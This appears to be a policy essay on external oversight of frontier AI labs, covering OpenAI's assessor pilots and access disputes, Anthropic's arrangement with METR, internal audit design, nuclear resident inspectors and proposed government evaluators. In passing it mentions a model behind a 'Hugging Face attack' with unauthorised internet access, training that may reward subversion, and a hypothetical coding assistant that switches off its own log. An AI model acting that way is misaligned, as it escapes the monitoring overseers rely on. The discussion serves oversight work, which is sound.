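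Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published unusually detailed terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, have six weeks from early December and can read the models' raw reasoning. They may ask for more access, and Transluce will publish its requests and any that OpenAI declined. Transluce accepts no payment, which removes one reason to be lenient, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. It still has another reason, because it hopes to return in early 2027 with broader access, on terms the two sides have not settled.

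The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit. The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so under the same terms Transluce could not have told the public what it found in that model. But Transluce will give its complete findings to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It must first raise any dispute with its contact at OpenAI, but can go directly to the committee if that doesn't settle it. Because the committee can delay launches, reporting to it privately may matter more than the public report.

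METR can choose its own priorities, but only within a single training run. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was less than METR had proposed. A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring depends on OpenAI and METR agreeing on its scope.

Goodfire's work hardly counts as a check on OpenAI's testing, because Goodfire will be helping to build the models, much as the first line does in the three lines model. Its work may well make the models safer. Zvi thinks it looks a lot like contract work, and notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

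### The dispute over access

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio, she said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. Slack might also show assessors warning signs like those some staff noticed before the Hugging Face attack.

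Zvi objects to the tasks themselves because none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. For example, Transluce could find that a test is excellent without learning whether anyone has ever delayed a launch because of it. OpenAI plans to share information about how test results affect releases only in Transluce's follow-up.

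OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Its head of frontier assurances, Lama Ahmad, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. But Transluce wrote that its access was not comparable to "employee-like" access, the standard Altman had set.

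The disagreement became public again in early December. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access and was trying to influence decisions while talks were still open. He said the assessors had access to OpenAI's largest training run so far, with its transcripts and monitors, and that Apollo could request more. Neither man identified a specific request OpenAI had refused, as Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) noted, so outsiders can't tell exactly how far Apollo's access extends.

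The scope of the assessment greatly affects what a clean result would mean. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that some part of a model's training rewarded subversion, and that half of this chance lies in the run the assessors can see. Finding nothing would lower the chance only to 18 percent, even if they were certain to catch any such problem in that run. If they could see all the training but missed such a problem one time in five, finding nothing would lower the chance to 8 percent. Nightingale's researchers expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion.

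### Anthropic and METR

Anthropic announced a more open arrangement a month before OpenAI. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to examine the evidence and report their conclusions. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with colleagues working on alignment risk.

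METR can publish without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic may ask for redactions in a few categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture, and METR can say publicly if it thinks a redaction was unjustified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of evaluators. SecureBio, a biosafety non-profit in the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs permission to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier see more and don't need permission. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier.

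To protect Anthropic's secrets, the six METR evaluators work separately even from colleagues who have other projects with the company, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. This makes leaks less likely, but it also prevents the six from asking most of METR to check their work.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, METR could state its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from other AI developers. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this post, not only the short list of categories announced in October. The post and the October announcement may reflect separate agreements.

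METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also disclosed that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty, because they can't interpret that evidence themselves. The arrangement is still better than the summer one at OpenAI, under which METR could not disclose the redactions on its own.

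*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few staff and too little independence, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it has. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. He wrote before Anthropic published its terms, which answer part of the worry about suppression. The terms don't address the team's size, and Anthropic could still end a voluntary arrangement, though an evaluator who can publicly explain why the access ended can at least make that decision embarrassing.

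### What an internal auditor would do

An internal auditor could check whether a company follows its own procedures. Zvi found this task missing from OpenAI's agreements. A model evaluation measures what a model can do or how it behaves, while an audit examines whether the people and systems around the model work as the company claims. For the invented coding assistant, an evaluator would run more sessions to see how often it switched off its log, while an auditor would pull the records of the last ten launches and check who received each serious finding, whether anyone retested the fixes, and what the chief executive read.

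Gomez and colleagues divide what an audit can examine into three levels, which differ in how long the findings stay useful and how much the audit interferes with a launch.

| Level | Example of a question for the auditor | How quickly findings go out of date | Cost | Friction with launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Does the classifier reliably block harmful requests when attackers try to get round it? | Quickly | High | High |
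| Systems | Do the logs capture what matters, and who can reach unreleased models? | At a medium rate | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Do warnings reach the board, and who can override a release decision? | Slowly | Low | Low |

The governance level looks like the best place to start, because it costs the least and needs the fewest AI specialists. It would also have covered the warnings OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face attack. An auditor could have found that problem without understanding much about the models, by asking for every report of unauthorised internet access and tracing who had read each one.

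Gomez and colleagues favour a mixed audit team, in which a chief audit executive employed by the company brings in outside specialists for particular audits. The company can then let its own auditors see the most sensitive material and give the outsiders only what they need. An entirely in-house team would leak less than a fully outsourced one but might seem less independent.

The audit executive proposes a plan based on the company's largest risks, and the board approves it. The auditors therefore go to the board with both their findings and their choice of subjects, so a research chief can't avoid an audit by leaving his own department off the list. The protection is weaker if the founders control the board. Schuett, whom Gomez and colleagues cite, warned that auditors might struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders.

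An audit can run every year, every quarter, continuously, or when something goes wrong. A company can mix these by reviewing its decision rules once a year and checking access logs continuously. More frequent audits stay relevant, but safety staff have to spend more time answering questions. If each quarterly audit took 10 person-weeks from the hypothetical ten-person team, the four audits would take 40 of its 460 person-weeks a year, or almost 9 percent.

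Auditors need four kinds of information:

- organisation charts and policies
- internal reports and descriptions of how controls should work
- interviews, incident records and test results
- technical material such as logs, code and the models themselves

The last two kinds show whether the controls work in practice, but the technical material is also the most attractive to thieves. Gomez and colleagues suggest protections such as tiered access, time limits and clean rooms, which are secure places where people can examine material without taking it away.

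Few AI companies' policies mention internal audit, and most outside checks still concern particular abilities or safeguards. Some companies have security certifications, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was checking the companies' overall governance or their compliance with safety frameworks.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that a bank doesn't choose its examiners. American nuclear power plants have a similar system, whose rules address several of the complaints about OpenAI's agreements.

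The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two per site. They work there full time and watch routine operations as well as formal tests. Federal rules give them the same immediate access as regular employees, subject to security and radiation checks. The rules also forbid staff from warning each other that an inspector has arrived, unless the inspector asks them to. Workers can talk to the inspectors without the operator's permission, and the law prohibits retaliation against those who raise safety concerns.

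Nuclear plant operators pay for much of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) work through compulsory fees, so a harsh report doesn't put the inspectors' income at risk. The NRC publishes most inspection reports, apart from those on security. Resident inspectors can't close a plant themselves, but the NRC can order it to shut down. No outside assessor at an AI company is backed by an agency with similar power.

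An inspector who spends years at one plant makes friends there and may start to see its problems the way its managers do, which regulators call capture. The NRC has therefore limited a posting to seven years, and it bars its inspectors from owning shares in the companies they oversee. An inspector who leaves takes some knowledge of the plant with them, although the second inspector can preserve part of it if the two don't leave together.

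Inspectors on site can still miss a serious fault. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. The NRC's review faulted both the agency and the operator for not following up on known warnings.

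Seven years would be far too long for an inspector to stay at an AI company, because the technology changes quickly. A limit of a year or two might be better, but there may not be enough qualified people to rotate. OpenAI's protocols do include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. AI inspectors would also lack the detailed technical standards that nuclear inspectors use to judge whether a plant is breaking the rules.

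### Proposals for government evaluators

By late 2026, outside evaluation of AI companies depended largely on the companies' promises. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI had signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent evaluators. OpenAI cites the accord as one reason for its four agreements. The companies still choose the evaluators and negotiate the terms.

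The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress as of 4 December 2026, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and create a regulator in the Commerce Department, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in the publication Transformer. Most of its measures would take effect after 18 months. At the 2026 rate, the average leading company would release about ten main models in that time.

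Companies also fear losing secrets through government evaluators, especially if those evaluators later work for a competitor. Limiting where evaluators can work next could reduce this risk, but it might also discourage the few people with the right skills from taking the job.

The objection that officials could abuse their access to companies for political ends is harder to answer. The podcast host Rob Wiblin writes that some officials in the Trump administration are extremely hostile to Anthropic, and would probably use any discretion over it to extract political concessions while ignoring dangerous research. He also worries about giving control of AI companies to the same people who control the armed forces and intelligence services. He is arguing against exclusive federal power to stop AI development, but his argument also applies to evaluators, since an official who can read a company's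 internal messages could learn much more than its safety record. An evaluator would be harder to misuse if she worked for an independent agency, with fixed duties and limits on what she could share.

Wiblin would rather leave much of the power with the states. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated privately would bar states from requiring AI companies to obtain independent evaluations or report incidents, and he calculates that it would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. Anthropic can reasonably want one set of national rules, but a federal law that removed the states' requirements without an equally strong replacement would leave evaluation voluntary. After heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the draft so that states could set standards for evaluators.
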